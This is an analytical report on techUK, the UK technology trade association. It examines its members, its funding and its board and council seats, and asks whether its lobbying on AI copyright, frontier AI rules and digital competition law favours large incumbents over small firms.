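# techUK: who its members are, who pays for it, who governs it, and whether it speaks for Big Tech

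## What techUK is, who its members are and who pays for it

techUK is the main trade association of the UK technology industry. A trade association is a body that companies in one industry pay to represent them to government and to provide shared services, such as events and market information. According to techUK's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for 2025, it had 1,142 member organisations that year, from very small software firms to Google and Microsoft. Critics of such bodies argue that they voice the interests of their biggest members in the name of a whole industry. For techUK that would mean speaking for Big Tech, the largest technology companies, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta. techUK presents itself as the voice of the entire UK technology sector and points out that most of its members are small.

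### Origins and legal form

techUK began as Intellect, which two older associations, the Federation of Electronic Industries and the Computer Services and Software Association, formed by merging. Postcode Anywhere (2013), a software company whose chief executive sat on Intellect's board, dated the founding to May 2002. Coultard (2003), in *Frank Coultard column*, put the new body's membership at more than 1,000 companies. It had shrunk to about 800 by the time Intellect relaunched as techUK, on 7 November 2013 according to UKTN's *New tech industry trade body launches connects tech clusters across Britain* (2013). Julian David, who had run Intellect since March 2012, led the change and was still chief executive when techUK published its 2025 accounts in May 2026.

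Under its new name, techUK hoped to become a focal point for the whole sector, whereas Intellect had simply represented its members, according to Computer Weekly's *Intellect relaunches as TechUK and targets 500,000 new UK IT jobs*. In New Electronics' *New name, new outlook*, David spoke of representing everything "from chips to clicks". He also told Computer Weekly that recent research had found about a quarter of a million technology firms in the UK. The 800 members of 2013 were about 0.3% of that total, and today's 1,142 would be less than 0.5%. Members must account for a far larger share of the industry's sales and jobs, since they include some of its biggest employers, but the great majority of British technology firms do not belong to techUK and pay it nothing.

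techUK is a private company limited by guarantee. The company is older than Intellect. Endole's *Techuk Ltd*, a page of company-register data, gives its incorporation date as 14 February 1975. Instead of shareholders, who put in capital and usually vote in proportion to their shares, a company limited by guarantee has members, who each promise a fixed sum towards its debts if it fails. techUK's *Articles of Association* (2021) sets that sum at £1 and keeps the promise in force for a year after a member leaves. A departing member has no claim on the company's funds.

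techUK has no shares to sell, so nobody can buy a bigger stake in it, and it pays no dividends. Its 2025 profit of £624,983 after tax went into reserves, which stood at £3,815,407 at the end of the year. If a large member has more influence than its single vote gives it, that influence must come from something else, such as a seat on the Main Board (techUK's legal board of directors, which also sets the fees) or the amount of money it pays techUK.

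### Two categories of membership

In its membership brochure, techUK (2026) defines a Full Member as any company that provides a digital technology, product, service or application. An Affiliate Member is any business with an interest in the sector, such as a law firm or accountancy practice. Affiliate Members, called "Other Members" in techUK's articles of association, have no vote.

The first category is very wide. The articles define the technology sector to include the "utilisation" of computers and software as well as their supply, and the board may add further areas of business. Read literally, that covers almost any large company with an IT department. techUK's current joining page, *Become a Member*, has separate headings for SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises), large enterprises and affiliates. The articles reserve some board seats for smaller companies, but under them SMEs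 and large enterprises, including Microsoft, all join as Full Members with one vote each.

### The accounts for 2025

Subscriptions pay for most of what techUK does, and in 2025 they paid for more of it than the year before.

| Source of income | 2025 | Share | 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership subscriptions | £9,031,596 | 80% | £8,091,448 | 76% |
| Training, conferences and events | £1,528,391 | 14% | £1,581,975 | 15% |
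| Project work | £686,708 | 6% | £937,666 | 9% |
| Turnover | £11,246,695 | 100% | £10,611,089 | 100% |

Subscription income grew by almost 12% while the other two lines fell. Government bodies provided £72,166 of the income from project work, or 0.6% of turnover, so techUK does not depend on the state for its funds. Government matters to it far more as a customer of its members. Of the 24 programmes in the techUK brochure, three come under policy and 14 under "Developing Markets", which includes central government, defence, health, and justice and emergency services.

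techUK spent £7,090,874 on staff in 2025, two-thirds of its administrative expenses. It had an average staff of 101, up from 94. Eighty-four delivered programmes and events, 11 did administrative work and six worked for TechSkills, a subsidiary that accredits technology courses.

For their subscription, members get places on working groups, newsletters, events (more than 450 of them free to members in 2025) and introductions to officials and possible customers. techUK counted 47 engagements with ministers that year and 283 meetings with civil servants. It also offers business services. The oldest is software escrow, in which techUK holds a program's source code as a neutral party between developer and customer, and releases it only on agreed legal conditions. Members can also hire meeting rooms at a discount (65% for SMEs), with a free allowance worth £500 a year on top.

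techUK also offers sponsorship packages to members who want more exposure than their subscription brings, for instance at dinners and conferences. Its accounting policies group event sponsorship with conference fees, so the money is presumably part of the £1.5 million in income from training, conferences and events. techUK does not disclose how much of that is sponsorship or who paid it. A company with a large marketing budget can evidently pay techUK a good deal more than its subscription, but the whole £1.5 million is 14% of turnover.

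This mix of services makes it harder to infer whose views prevail from who pays, because many firms may not be paying for lobbying at all. On the joining page, Anthony Levy, founder of Circularity First, credits techUK with making it much easier to get into the Ministry of Defence. Testimonials are advertising, but a firm that joined to win defence contracts may have no opinion on what techUK tells ministers about AI, so its subscription is poor evidence that it agrees.

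### How small the small members are

techUK has published several figures for its SME members. The accounts have 63% of the membership, the 2026 brochure has "Over 700" firms and the joining page has "Over 65%". On an older page for small firms, techUK claims over 600. The chief executive's biography on techUK's *Our team* also has more than 600, this time counting "SMEs and ScaleUP companies" together. At the foot of its website techUK settles for "the majority of which are SMEs".

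These figures mostly agree, and all of them put SMEs in the majority. Of 1,142 members, 63% is about 719, which fits both "over 600" and "over 700", and the lower figure is probably out of date. Only "Over 65%" does not fit, since it would need at least 743 SMEs among the 1,142 members. SMEs were already the majority in earlier years. An old techUK leaflet gives over 550 SMEs among more than 950 members, and CSaP's *Julian David*, a biography on the site of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, gives more than 500 among some 850.

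techUK uses a broad definition of "small", though. In its March 2026 call for board nominations, techUK (2026) defines an SME as a member with a global turnover of no more than £54 million and no more than 250 employees worldwide, limits that it takes from the Companies Act 2006. The definition covers both a founder working alone and a company with 240 staff and sales of £50 million. techUK itself would fall well within it. ITS UK, a transport technology association, sets lower limits for its "small business" band, at a turnover of £6.5 million and 50 employees.

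The word "global" in techUK's definition of an SME appears meant to keep out the small British office of a large foreign company. But it takes no account of a firm's market value or its investors. An AI company with 200 employees and little revenue would count as an SME even if investors valued it in the billions.

Some members also outgrow the SME category after joining. Yoti, a digital identity company, had fewer than 50 people when it joined, according to Julie Dawson, its chief regulatory and policy officer, and now has nearly 500. That is almost twice the SME limit, which puts Yoti among the roughly 423 members, 37% of the total, that are not SMEs. This group includes Google, but it is not a Big Tech bloc, because it also includes much smaller firms like Yoti.

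### The large members

techUK's own pages identify several of the largest. In a January 2026 statement about a government scheme to train workers in AI skills, techUK named as members Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, SAS and Salesforce. techUK's *Cloud Leadership Committee*, a list of the people who joined that committee for 2024, has Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and IBM in its column of member companies. The evidence for Apple is older and second-hand. A Bloomberg report of June 2023, which ran as The Star's *Tech firms warn of UK losing its business allure*, described Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Apple as members.

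Counting Apple, that makes four Big Tech companies, or 0.35% of the membership. IBM would be a fifth very large American member. The large members are varied, and those in the statement on AI skills include BT, a British telecoms operator; Sage, a British software company; and Barclays, a bank.

### Share of members and share of money

The member count doesn't show who pays the £9 million in subscriptions. That income averages about £7,900 across 1,142 members, though the true full-year average is probably a little higher because the 248 members who joined during 2025 paid for only part of the year. SMEs would supply 63% of the money if every member paid the same amount, but their share drops quickly if they pay less than the average.

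The fees in the first column of this table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the point, and techUK has not published any of them.

| Assumed average SME fee | SMEs' share of subscription income | Average fee for the other 423 members |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 8% | £19,650 |
| £2,000 | 16% | £17,950 |
| £4,000 | 32% | £14,550 |
| £6,280 | 50% | £10,680 |

The 719 SMEs probably supply well under half of techUK's subscription income. To supply half, they would have to pay about £6,280 each on average, which looks high beside the published fees of two other British trade associations. ITS UK charges £315 a year to a micro business, £1,600 to a small one and £2,150 to a medium-sized one. If all of techUK's SMEs paid £2,150, they would supply 17% of its subscriptions. BESA, an association for education suppliers, has a *Fee Structure* that rises with a member's turnover in that market, and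 a firm would need sales there of about £14 million before its fee reached £6,280. techUK may well charge more than either body, since it offers more, but its SMEs would have to be unusually large or its fees unusually steep for them to supply half the money.

techUK could settle the matter by publishing its own scale. Its joining page leads to an enquiry form instead, and the brochure refers interested companies to the membership team. No large member appears to have disclosed what it pays either. The split of techUK's income by size of member is not public.

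Even if the larger members supply most of the money, Big Tech may not. For Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple to supply even a tenth of the subscription income between them, each would have to pay about £226,000 a year. To supply half, each would have to pay over £1.1 million. Some associations rule out payments on that scale. The British Adhesives and Sealants Association (BASA) charges a percentage of turnover, but its *Annual (12 Month) Company Membership Fees* sets a ceiling of £15,675. Under that ceiling, the four companies would together supply at most 0.7% of techUK's subscriptions. techUK's top fee is probably higher, though it is not known by how much, because on the £2,000 assumption the average for all 423 larger members already exceeds BASA's maximum.

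However, a member can have some hold over an association without supplying most of its money, if it would be expensive to lose. techUK's members can leave by giving six months' notice before their renewal date. techUK lists membership income and retention first among the risks in its accounts, and reports that retention became harder in 2025. Losing a firm that pays £2,000 would cost techUK 0.02% of its subscription income. If some member pays £200,000, losing it would cost 2.2%, nearly as much as three average employees. techUK has reserves equal to about four months of its spending, so it could survive either loss, but its managers would have much more reason to worry about the second.

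## How techUK is governed and who sits on its boards

techUK's articles of association (2021) give each Full Member one vote at general meetings, provided it has paid what it owes. A large company that wants more influence needs a seat on one of techUK's boards, or a say in which issues the boards and staff take up and what they say about them.

### What the members can decide

SMEs make up 63% of the membership, so they would have a majority at a general meeting that everyone attended, and a simple majority is enough to appoint a director. Their exact share of the votes is not public, because techUK does not say how many of its members are non-voting affiliates. Members can also order the board to do something, or to stop doing it, but only by special resolution, which under the Companies Act needs three-quarters of the votes. The larger members could therefore block one by voting together.

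In practice far fewer members may attend. The quorum is twelve voting members, about 1% of the total, and nine of them could pass a special resolution. A small organised group could in theory control a poorly attended meeting, but it would struggle to do so by surprise, because techUK must give members at least 14 days' notice and announce the general nature of any business that is not routine. The 2025 annual report does not mention any use of the power to direct the board.

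Otherwise the Main Board decides. It sets the fees and membership rules, and under the terms of reference techUK (2022) published for its boards, it also determines "major public policy priorities and actions". The articles don't require techUK to put policy positions to its members. A firm that dislikes what techUK tells ministers about AI has to win over the directors, a council or the staff, or find enough allies for a special resolution.

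### Seats on the Main Board

The board has up to 36 directors. Up to 10 are Elected Directors from SMEs and up to 24 are Selected Directors. The other two, the chief executive and the finance director, can speak at meetings but not vote. If every seat were full, Elected Directors would hold 29% of the voting seats, less than half the SMEs' share of the membership.

Small firms' share could exceed that 29%, because a Selected Director may also come from a small firm or from outside the membership. The 29% isn't guaranteed, though, because the articles allow "up to" 10 Elected Directors without setting a minimum and let the board choose a different composition for itself.

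Sitting directors have a large say in who joins them. The Nominations Committee proposes the Selected Directors, the board approves them and the annual general meeting ratifies the choice. The committee has seven places, for the president, the previous president, the deputy president, the vice-president of operations, the chief executive and two Elected Directors, whom the other Elected Directors choose. It has to consider candidates' company size, part of the industry, location, expertise and past contribution. SMEs are guaranteed only two places on the committee, though an officer may also come from a small firm.

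### The election of 2026

Four elected seats fell vacant in 2026, and in March techUK invited nominations from its SME members. Only a member's authorised representative, normally its chief executive or another senior manager, could nominate someone, either themselves or a colleague. The firm had to have paid its subscription in full and could not be in its notice period.

In April techUK sent the nominations to all its member companies, including large ones. Each company could vote for up to four candidates before the ballot closed on 24 April (techUK, 2026). Candidates could campaign on social media but risked disqualification if they sent mass emails to members. The email rule probably helped candidates whom other members already knew from techUK events.

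The candidates with the most votes go to the Nominations Committee, then to the Main Board for approval and then to the annual meeting in July for ratification. The articles require only the election and the ratification, and techUK's terms of reference add the committee and board steps. For elected seats, the committee is supposed to check that the election followed the rules and pass on the winners without choosing among them. The board could presumably still refuse to approve a winner, but nothing techUK has published suggests it ever has.

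At least 14 people stood, and their firms were small. The largest, a public-sector consultancy called BetterGov, had 112 employees and a turnover of £15.5 million, well below techUK's limits for an SME. The smallest had no revenue yet and no staff besides its founder.

Several candidates said they wanted to strengthen the voice of small firms. Guthrie Holliday of BetterGov wanted them to have "real influence over policy, procurement and delivery standards". Anthony Levy of Circularity First, a sustainable IT company with 20 employees, thought one of techUK's ongoing challenges was staying equally relevant to its largest and smaller members. Candidates for SME seats have an obvious reason to say such things, but Levy was also speaking as an insider, since he was already co-chair of techUK's Climate Council and recruited members for it.

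In July, techUK (2026) announced eight new directors, including both men and Nicola Hayes of Platform Markets Group, an events company with seven employees. Georgina O'Toole of the analyst firm TechMarketView, a director since 2019, also stood and kept her seat. These four presumably won election, although techUK did not say in the announcement which directors were elected and which were selected.

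### When techUK reserved the elected seats

Large companies used to be able to stand too. In an old call for candidates, techUK encouraged nominations from "companies of all sizes". techUK (2019) announced that the winners came from Roke Manor Research, TechMarketView, CognitionX and CGI, a large IT services company. In May 2021 the four seats went to Adobe, HPE, Zoom and UKCloud. techUK (2021) said at the time that nominations were open to all member companies.

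techUK almost certainly changed the rule on 14 July 2021, eight weeks after the board approved those appointments. It amended its articles that day, and the amended version restricts the elected seats to small and medium-sized companies (SMEs). A techUK ballot page, apparently for the 2022 election, refers to nominations from SME members, and techUK (2024) invited nominations only from them.

techUK does not appear to have explained the change. The obvious guess is that the result in May prompted it, since large American companies had just won three of the four seats open to a vote. But techUK may have been preparing the amendment before then.

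The 2021 result is odd because SMEs were already a majority of the members and each had as many votes as Adobe. Either many SMEs did not vote or many preferred candidates from well-known companies. techUK does not seem to publish the turnout, so it's hard to tell which. Equal votes did not produce a board that reflected the membership. The reservation fixed this for up to 10 seats but did not change the 24 selected seats.

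### The Main Board in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the board page of techUK listed 31 people, including the chief executive and the finance director. The other 29 came from these organisations:

| Type of organisation | Directors | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Large American companies | 6 | Adobe, DXC Technology, HP, Intel, Salesforce, Visa |
| Large British companies | 6 | BAE Systems, BT, Deloitte, FDM, London Stock Exchange Group, Ocado |
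| Other large companies | 6 | Accenture, Airbus, Atos, Cellnex, Samsung, SAP |
| Smaller organisations | 10 | AutogenAI, BetterGov, Climate Essentials, CyberHive, Informetis, Platform Markets Group, Rowvar, TechMarketView, TechWM, Wellmind Health |
| Charity and education | 1 | Bletchley Park Trust and Institute of Coding |

Large companies thus have 62% of these directors and smaller organisations 34%, almost the reverse of their shares of the membership. The 34% is approximate because, for example, techUK gives no headcount for AutogenAI or Informetis. Without those two, the smaller organisations' share would be 28%. The page leaves out Levy and Kerry Sinclair of the software company Sage, whom techUK had announced as directors in July, and it is unclear whether they have left. Including them would give large companies 19 directors and smaller organisations 11, which would change the shares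 little.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Apple and Meta have no directors on this list. Microsoft and IBM each had one earlier, in both cases Nicola Hodson. She was at Microsoft when techUK reselected her in 2019 and later moved to IBM, and she was techUK's deputy president during her time at each company. The deputy president gets a place on the Nominations Committee. The 2025 accounts, which techUK approved in May 2026, still include Hodson among the directors but do not give anyone's employer. By December she was no longer on the board page, which showed no deputy president.

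Google and Amazon may have had directors in the past too, but none of the new directors techUK announced in 2021, 2025 or 2026 came from either company. The board changes quickly. Ten of the 34 directors listed in the accounts were no longer on the page by December, including Sarah Walker of Cisco and Penny Williams of CDW, whom techUK (2025) had appointed the year before.

IBM has another connection to techUK through Julian David, the chief executive. According to his techUK staff biography, he held senior posts at IBM, including vice-president for small and medium business and the public sector, and later worked as a consultant to small technology firms. He had left IBM by 2012, when he took over techUK's predecessor, so his career there is weak evidence that IBM has any influence over techUK today. David has no vote on the board, but he sits on the Nominations Committee and manages the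 staff.

Big Tech does not control the Main Board through its own directors, and it may have little need to. An ordinary director's commitment is four two-hour meetings a year. techUK responded to more than 50 government consultations in 2025, so the board cannot have discussed many of them in detail in eight hours.

### The councils

techUK leaves much of the detailed work to its councils, many of which it used to call committees or steering boards. Each council steers a programme, such as cloud computing or defence. The AI and Data Analytics Leadership Committee, formed in August 2024 for a two-year term, filled this role for AI (techUK, 2024). Its terms of reference made it an "issue filter" that decided which AI issues techUK should address. It also led techUK's responses on AI policy. Each company could have only one representative on the committee, and each representative had one vote.

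The committee had 36 members. Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the chip company NVIDIA had one each, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had none. Four members came from law firms. Law firms normally join techUK as affiliates without a vote, but on this committee their lawyers had the same vote as Microsoft's representative.

techUK's *Cloud Council*, a page from November 2026, shows 32 people, including the chair. Google has a seat. So does IBM, whose subsidiary Red Hat has another. The page shows nobody from Microsoft or Amazon, both of which had people on the predecessor committee in 2024, though it gives no employer for one member.

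techUK does not publish the size of the firms on either body, so the first three SME figures in the table below are estimates from the names and descriptions. For two other councils it does give the split. techUK (2026) counted 10 SMEs and 16 larger companies on its Digital Twins Council, which deals with virtual models of physical things, and techUK (2026) counted nine and 19 on the council for justice and the emergency services. The defence figure comes from the rules that techUK (2024) set for electing its defence board.

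| Body | Seats counted | From SMEs | SME share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Board, without staff | 29 | about 10 | 34% |
| AI and Data Analytics Leadership Committee, 2024–26 | 36 | 6 to 9 | 17–25% |
| Cloud Council | 32 | 8 to 11 | 25–34% |
| Digital Twins Council | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| Justice and Emergency Services Council | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| Defence board, elected seats | 25 | 5 reserved | 20% |

Large companies have most of the seats on all six, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon together had 6% on the AI committee and have 3% on the Cloud Council. SMEs had a smaller share on the AI committee than on most of the others. The defence board's voting rules made it difficult for SMEs to win more seats, because each company could vote for up to 20 large organisations but no more than five SMEs.

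The AI committee's term ran out in August 2026. techUK's *Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's page as of December, lists no elected successor. The programme instead has an AI Forum, which has no elected seats and is open to any member. techUK describes it as a platform "to shape techUK's thinking". Small firms that might have lost an election can take part, but the page does not mention a limit on how many people one company can send.

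### How techUK forms a policy position

techUK's *Our programmes* says that members set the agenda for its work and help to "define policy positions". Usually, a council or staff team picks an issue and working groups then discuss it. Two working groups matter for regulation in general, and both are open to every member: techUK's *Public Policy Group*, which aims to build "industry consensus", and its *Digital Regulation Group*. According to techUK, members of a group can see position papers, consultations and drafts on the group's web page, so they can comment before a paper is final. Growing companies sit on techUK's *Scale-Up Council* by invitation rather than election.

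techUK's staff run this process, and Antony Walker, the deputy chief executive, has overall responsibility for policy work. Staff therefore have a good deal of discretion, especially where members disagree. The AI committee could settle a dispute by a vote, but techUK has not published a general rule for what happens when a working group fails to agree. Looking for consensus protects any member that objects strongly enough, and it tends to produce positions that nobody minds very much.

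The members who attend meetings and comment on drafts will have the most influence, and large companies can pay people to do that. IBM sent its director of government and regulatory affairs to the AI committee, Microsoft sent a government affairs manager, and NVIDIA sent its head of UK public policy. Three of the small firms, Greenhouse AI, Modular Data and Sendient AI, sent their chief executives, who also had companies to run. It is much harder for a founder than for a full-time lobbyist to meet the committee's attendance rule, under which anyone who missed two quarterly meetings in a row, even with apologies, lost their seat unless the chair and staff made an exception.

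techUK does try to compensate for this. It has a head of SME engagement, whose job includes making sure that policy work benefits small firms, and it gives SME directors extra briefings. The Main Board also has an SME sub-group. Whether any of it changes the positions is hard to judge from outside, because the AI committee's notes went only to members and techUK does not publish the comments that companies make on its drafts.

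### Conflicts of interest

The conflict-of-interest rule in techUK's articles covers deals with techUK itself. A director with an interest in such a deal cannot vote on it or count towards the quorum, unless the interest is unlikely to cause a conflict, the members waive the rule or one of a few technical exceptions applies. Jon Young, techUK's vice-president of finance, is also a partner at Deloitte, so he could not normally vote on whether techUK should hire the firm. The accounts for 2025 disclose that techUK sometimes does business with members that have a director on the board, but they don't name the companies or give the amounts.

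The rule does not cover policy in which a director's employer has a stake. Alex Towers, BT's director of policy and public affairs, can vote on what techUK tells the government about telecoms regulation, and Chris Hulm, who leads Visa's public affairs team in the UK and Ireland, can vote on its position on payments. At least five of the 18 directors from large companies work in government relations or public policy, so influencing such decisions is part of their job. Company law also requires directors to act in techUK's interests, but techUK exists to promote its members' interests, so a director can sincerely believe that a policy that benefits BT or Visa also benefits the industry.

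Most trade associations would struggle to apply a stricter rule, because if every director whose employer had a stake in a policy had to leave the room, there would often be nobody left to vote. techUK could instead make directors declare their employers' interests before the board discusses a policy, but its articles don't require this.

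## Whether techUK speaks for incumbents on AI regulation

An incumbent is a company already established in a market, which may gain from rules that make entry harder or that leave its position alone. The charge that techUK speaks for incumbents goes roughly like this:

1. Large members supply more of techUK's money and more of the policy staff who take part in its work.
2. This shapes the positions techUK takes.
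3. Where large and small firms disagree, techUK sides with the large ones or stays silent.
4. techUK then presents the result as the voice of the whole sector.

Hardly anyone seems to have published the argument that techUK in particular speaks for incumbents on AI regulation. The nearest thing in the press is a 2023 Bloomberg article, carried by The Star, that called techUK a "lobby group" and picked out three Big Tech companies from its almost 1,000 members. But the article was about a report in which techUK complained that Britain was a "broken" economy for growing startups. A sceptic could reply that startups make a more sympathetic case for lighter regulation than Google does, though Bloomberg didn't say this.

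Criticism of Big Tech lobbying in general is much easier to find than criticism of techUK, but it is not evidence against techUK. In The Guardian's *Labour's open door to big tech leaves critics crying foul* (2025), Tim Flagg, who runs UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, complained of a "huge imbalance between a handful of global players" and thousands of smaller AI businesses. He was talking about companies that influence Downing Street directly rather than through a trade association, and the article did not mention techUK. In Brussels, campaigners have accused several trade associations by name of lobbying to weaken safeguards. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* lists the associations' responses, and none is from techUK.

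### From money to positions

Large members probably do supply most of the money, and some of them sent full-time policy staff to the AI committee.

Large members' influence on techUK's positions is much harder to establish than their contributions of money and staff. techUK can reply that its policy working groups are open to every member and that each Full Member has one vote. It could add that when a large company pays someone to read a 200-page consultation, small firms that want the same answer benefit too. Even if Microsoft's lawyers drafted most of a position, a 20-person software firm might have chosen the same one.

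When large and small firms agree, outsiders can't tell whether large members have captured techUK or all its members share an interest. Only disagreements help distinguish the two, and even then it matters what the small members would have chosen for themselves. techUK could survey members before taking a position and publish the answers by company size. Its drafts would also help. If a draft changed after one large member objected, against the wishes of most SMEs that commented, that would be strong evidence of capture. If the SMEs had asked for the same change, it would point to a shared interest.

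Even without techUK's help, a researcher should be able to compare what its small members asked for with what techUK asked for, because regulators often publish consultation responses and techUK has a public directory of members. Firms that respond are not typical, though, and some small ones are afraid to respond.

### Copyright and AI training

In May 2025 the House of Lords was trying to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI developers disclose which copyright works they had used. techUK objected that "This is not a copyright bill" and asked Parliament to give the government time to work through its own consultation. techUK (2025) then wrote to Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, to repeat that the bill was the wrong place for such a rule. The objection was to the procedure, but a delay would also let AI developers avoid a duty of disclosure for longer, and the largest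 developers presumably had the most to disclose.

The government's consultation covered text and data mining, the use of software to analyse large amounts of text or other data. Training an AI model involves copying the training material, and UK copyright law has a mining exception only for non-commercial research. The government's preferred option was to extend the exception to commercial training, let rights holders opt out, and require more transparency from developers.

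AI startups appear to have wanted much the same from copyright law as the large developers, or more. Three lobbyists gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025, and all of them supported a copyright exception (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). One was Vinous Ali of Startup Coalition, a UK lobby group for startups formerly called Coadec (the Coalition for a Digital Economy). Ali wanted a broad exception because licensing deals were mostly between large publishers and large AI developers, at prices British startups could not afford. On that reasoning, strict copyright protects incumbents such as Google, which can pay for a newspaper's archive when a new company can't.

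Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an international trade body for large technology firms, argued that training AI on publicly available material should not require payment, and that nobody needed transparency about training data to bring a copyright claim. techUK's deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, was more moderate. He defended the government's package, including its opt-out and transparency measures, and said it would help small rights holders negotiate. The Guardian reported that Google and OpenAI had both opposed the package by May 2025. It did not give their reasons, but both companies would have gained more from an exception without conditions.

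techUK's position on copyright therefore can't show that incumbents have captured the organisation, as long as Startup Coalition fairly represents what startups want. Some small AI companies probably disagree with Startup Coalition. The committee's chair mentioned a witness who already trained on licensed data, and a company like that would lose an advantage if its competitors could use similar material for free.

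techUK's members are more clearly divided between AI developers and copyright owners. Walker told the committee that many members were significant rights holders, but techUK still backed the copyright exception. This shows that techUK sometimes takes a side when its members' interests differ, though in this case they did not differ by company size.

techUK lost the argument. The committee advised against the exception on 6 March 2026, and techUK (2026) replied five days later that the growth of the UK's AI industry relied on one. A week after that the government gave up its preferred option. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Gov't Says AI Training Opt-Out Is Out*, 97% of the 11,520 respondents to the consultation had rejected it. The respondents chose themselves, so the figure says more about how well the creative industries organised than about what technology firms wanted.

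Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the government "no longer has a preferred option" on AI and copyright, City AM reported in *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash*. Ministers turned to narrower questions, such as digital replicas of performers and labelling AI-generated content. techUK complained in *A reset, not a retreat, on AI copyright* (2026) that the government had "effectively parked" text and data mining.

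### Binding rules for advanced AI models

In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models, as Bond noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The May 2026 King's Speech, which set out the government's programme of bills, had no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). In its analysis of that speech, techUK (2026) commented on 12 bills but did not ask for an AI bill or regret its absence. It welcomed "sandboxing" powers, which would let regulators temporarily suspend certain rules so that companies can run trials.

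techUK's policy page, *AI & Data*, is still written as though the government were preparing to legislate. It lists three priorities: a fair division of liability along the "AI value chain" (the companies that develop, supply and use a system), expert oversight, and rules that do not "inadvertently create barriers to market entry or scale-up". techUK thus accepts that there may be binding rules, but on this page it doesn't commit to a position on what they should require.

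A handful of developers, including some of techUK's largest members, would bear the direct cost, while small firms would be affected indirectly. In comments that BusinessCloud published in 2024, Leigh Bates of the accountancy firm PwC expected the rules to cover a small number of companies at first but to have much wider effects on firms that build on those companies' models. Those firms might pay more or wait longer for new models, but they might also benefit if developers had to test their models more thoroughly and tell customers about the risks. In the same article, Marc Warner, chief executive of the British company Faculty AI, called tighter rules for frontier systems sensible but warned against overreach.

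Large and small members would be most likely to disagree about liability. If an AI model causes harm inside a small company's product, the model's developer and the company would each prefer the other to pay. techUK calls for a "fair" division of liability, which gives neither side what it wants. An association captured by its largest members might choose this wording to avoid offending them, but so might any association that needs a consensus.

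The government has not ruled out further regulation. A government spokesperson said in September that existing rules might not always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October, ministers tabled an amendment on AI security incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith read the amendment as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

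The amendment leaves details to secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. techUK (2026) had complained in February that the bill already relied too heavily on secondary legislation, which ministers make with less parliamentary scrutiny. The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

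A general AI law looks less likely. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The lack of a law suits large developers, at least for now, but it is poor evidence of techUK's influence. Only the developers can withhold their models from Britain, and ministers would have to worry about that even without techUK.

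### Competition law

The interests of large and small firms differ most over the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, give a very powerful technology company "strategic market status" and impose rules on its conduct. Google's competitors benefit if the CMA can act quickly against Google, while Google benefits from being able to challenge the CMA's actions.

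When Neil Ross, then techUK's associate director for policy, gave evidence to MPs on the bill, he divided the members into the firms likely to receive the status, their immediate challengers, and a wider group that was less engaged. He said the challengers stood "to benefit the most" (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*, 2023).

#### The standard of appeal

The most divisive question about the bill was how a company could appeal against the CMA's decisions. In a judicial review, a tribunal asks whether the CMA acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, while in a merits appeal it can also ask whether the CMA decided correctly. A merits appeal gives a large company more ways to win, and it can take longer.

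techUK asked for "JR+", a version of judicial review that would give the tribunal more freedom over what to consider, and for appeals to take no more than about six months. In its written evidence, Microsoft went further and asked for a merits standard. techUK's position was therefore a compromise, but it was closer than the original bill to what Microsoft wanted. When the minister, Kevin Hollinrake, asked Ross whether he accepted a risk of a greater deterrent to the CMA acting against big companies, Ross said "Yes."

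JR+ would arguably have helped companies other than Big Tech too. *Appeals of Digital Markets Unit decisions* (Egerton-Doyle, 2023), published on techUK's website, pointed out that the CMA can also choose not to act. A challenger that thought the CMA had wrongly failed to act against Google might also want a fuller appeal. But the companies subject to the new rules would surely appeal more often, since they would have the most to lose from each decision.

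A Lords committee recommended keeping judicial review and rejected both a merits standard and JR+, according to the News Media Association's *NMA Welcomes Peers' Recommendation To Maintain Judicial Review Standard For Appeals*. The government then compromised, giving techUK part of what it had asked for. It allowed merits appeals against fines, kept judicial review for other decisions and clarified that a tribunal could consider whether those decisions were proportionate. Decisions under the Act are now mostly subject to judicial review, which gives the regulator substantial deference, according to Practical Law's *Challenging regulatory decisions* (2025).

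#### techUK's other requests

techUK's *Pro-competition regime for Digital Markets*, its briefing for the Lords, covers much more than appeals. The last column of this table is an inference from what each change would do.

| Subject | What techUK wanted | Who would probably gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | A "gating mechanism", such as the regulator's consent, before anyone could sue a designated company | Designated companies |
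| Price disputes | No power to force a designated company into a contract | Designated companies |
| Defence for conduct that benefits users | An exceptional defence with a high threshold | Challengers |
| Consultation | Assurances that the regulator would consult other firms while designing its remedies | Challengers |
| Confidentiality | Protection for other firms' evidence, like that for designated companies | Challengers |
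| Regulator's staff | More freedom to set pay, so that it could hire experts | Challengers |
| Accountability | An annual report to Parliament | Market leaders worried about future designation |

techUK asked for a better-staffed regulator, which an association that spoke only for Big Tech would be unlikely to do. But its requests on lawsuits and price disputes would have removed two of the stronger means that smaller companies and publishers had of challenging a designated firm. techUK described its suggested amendments as "non-contentious" among members, though it is surprising that no challenger objected to having to go through the regulator before suing Google.

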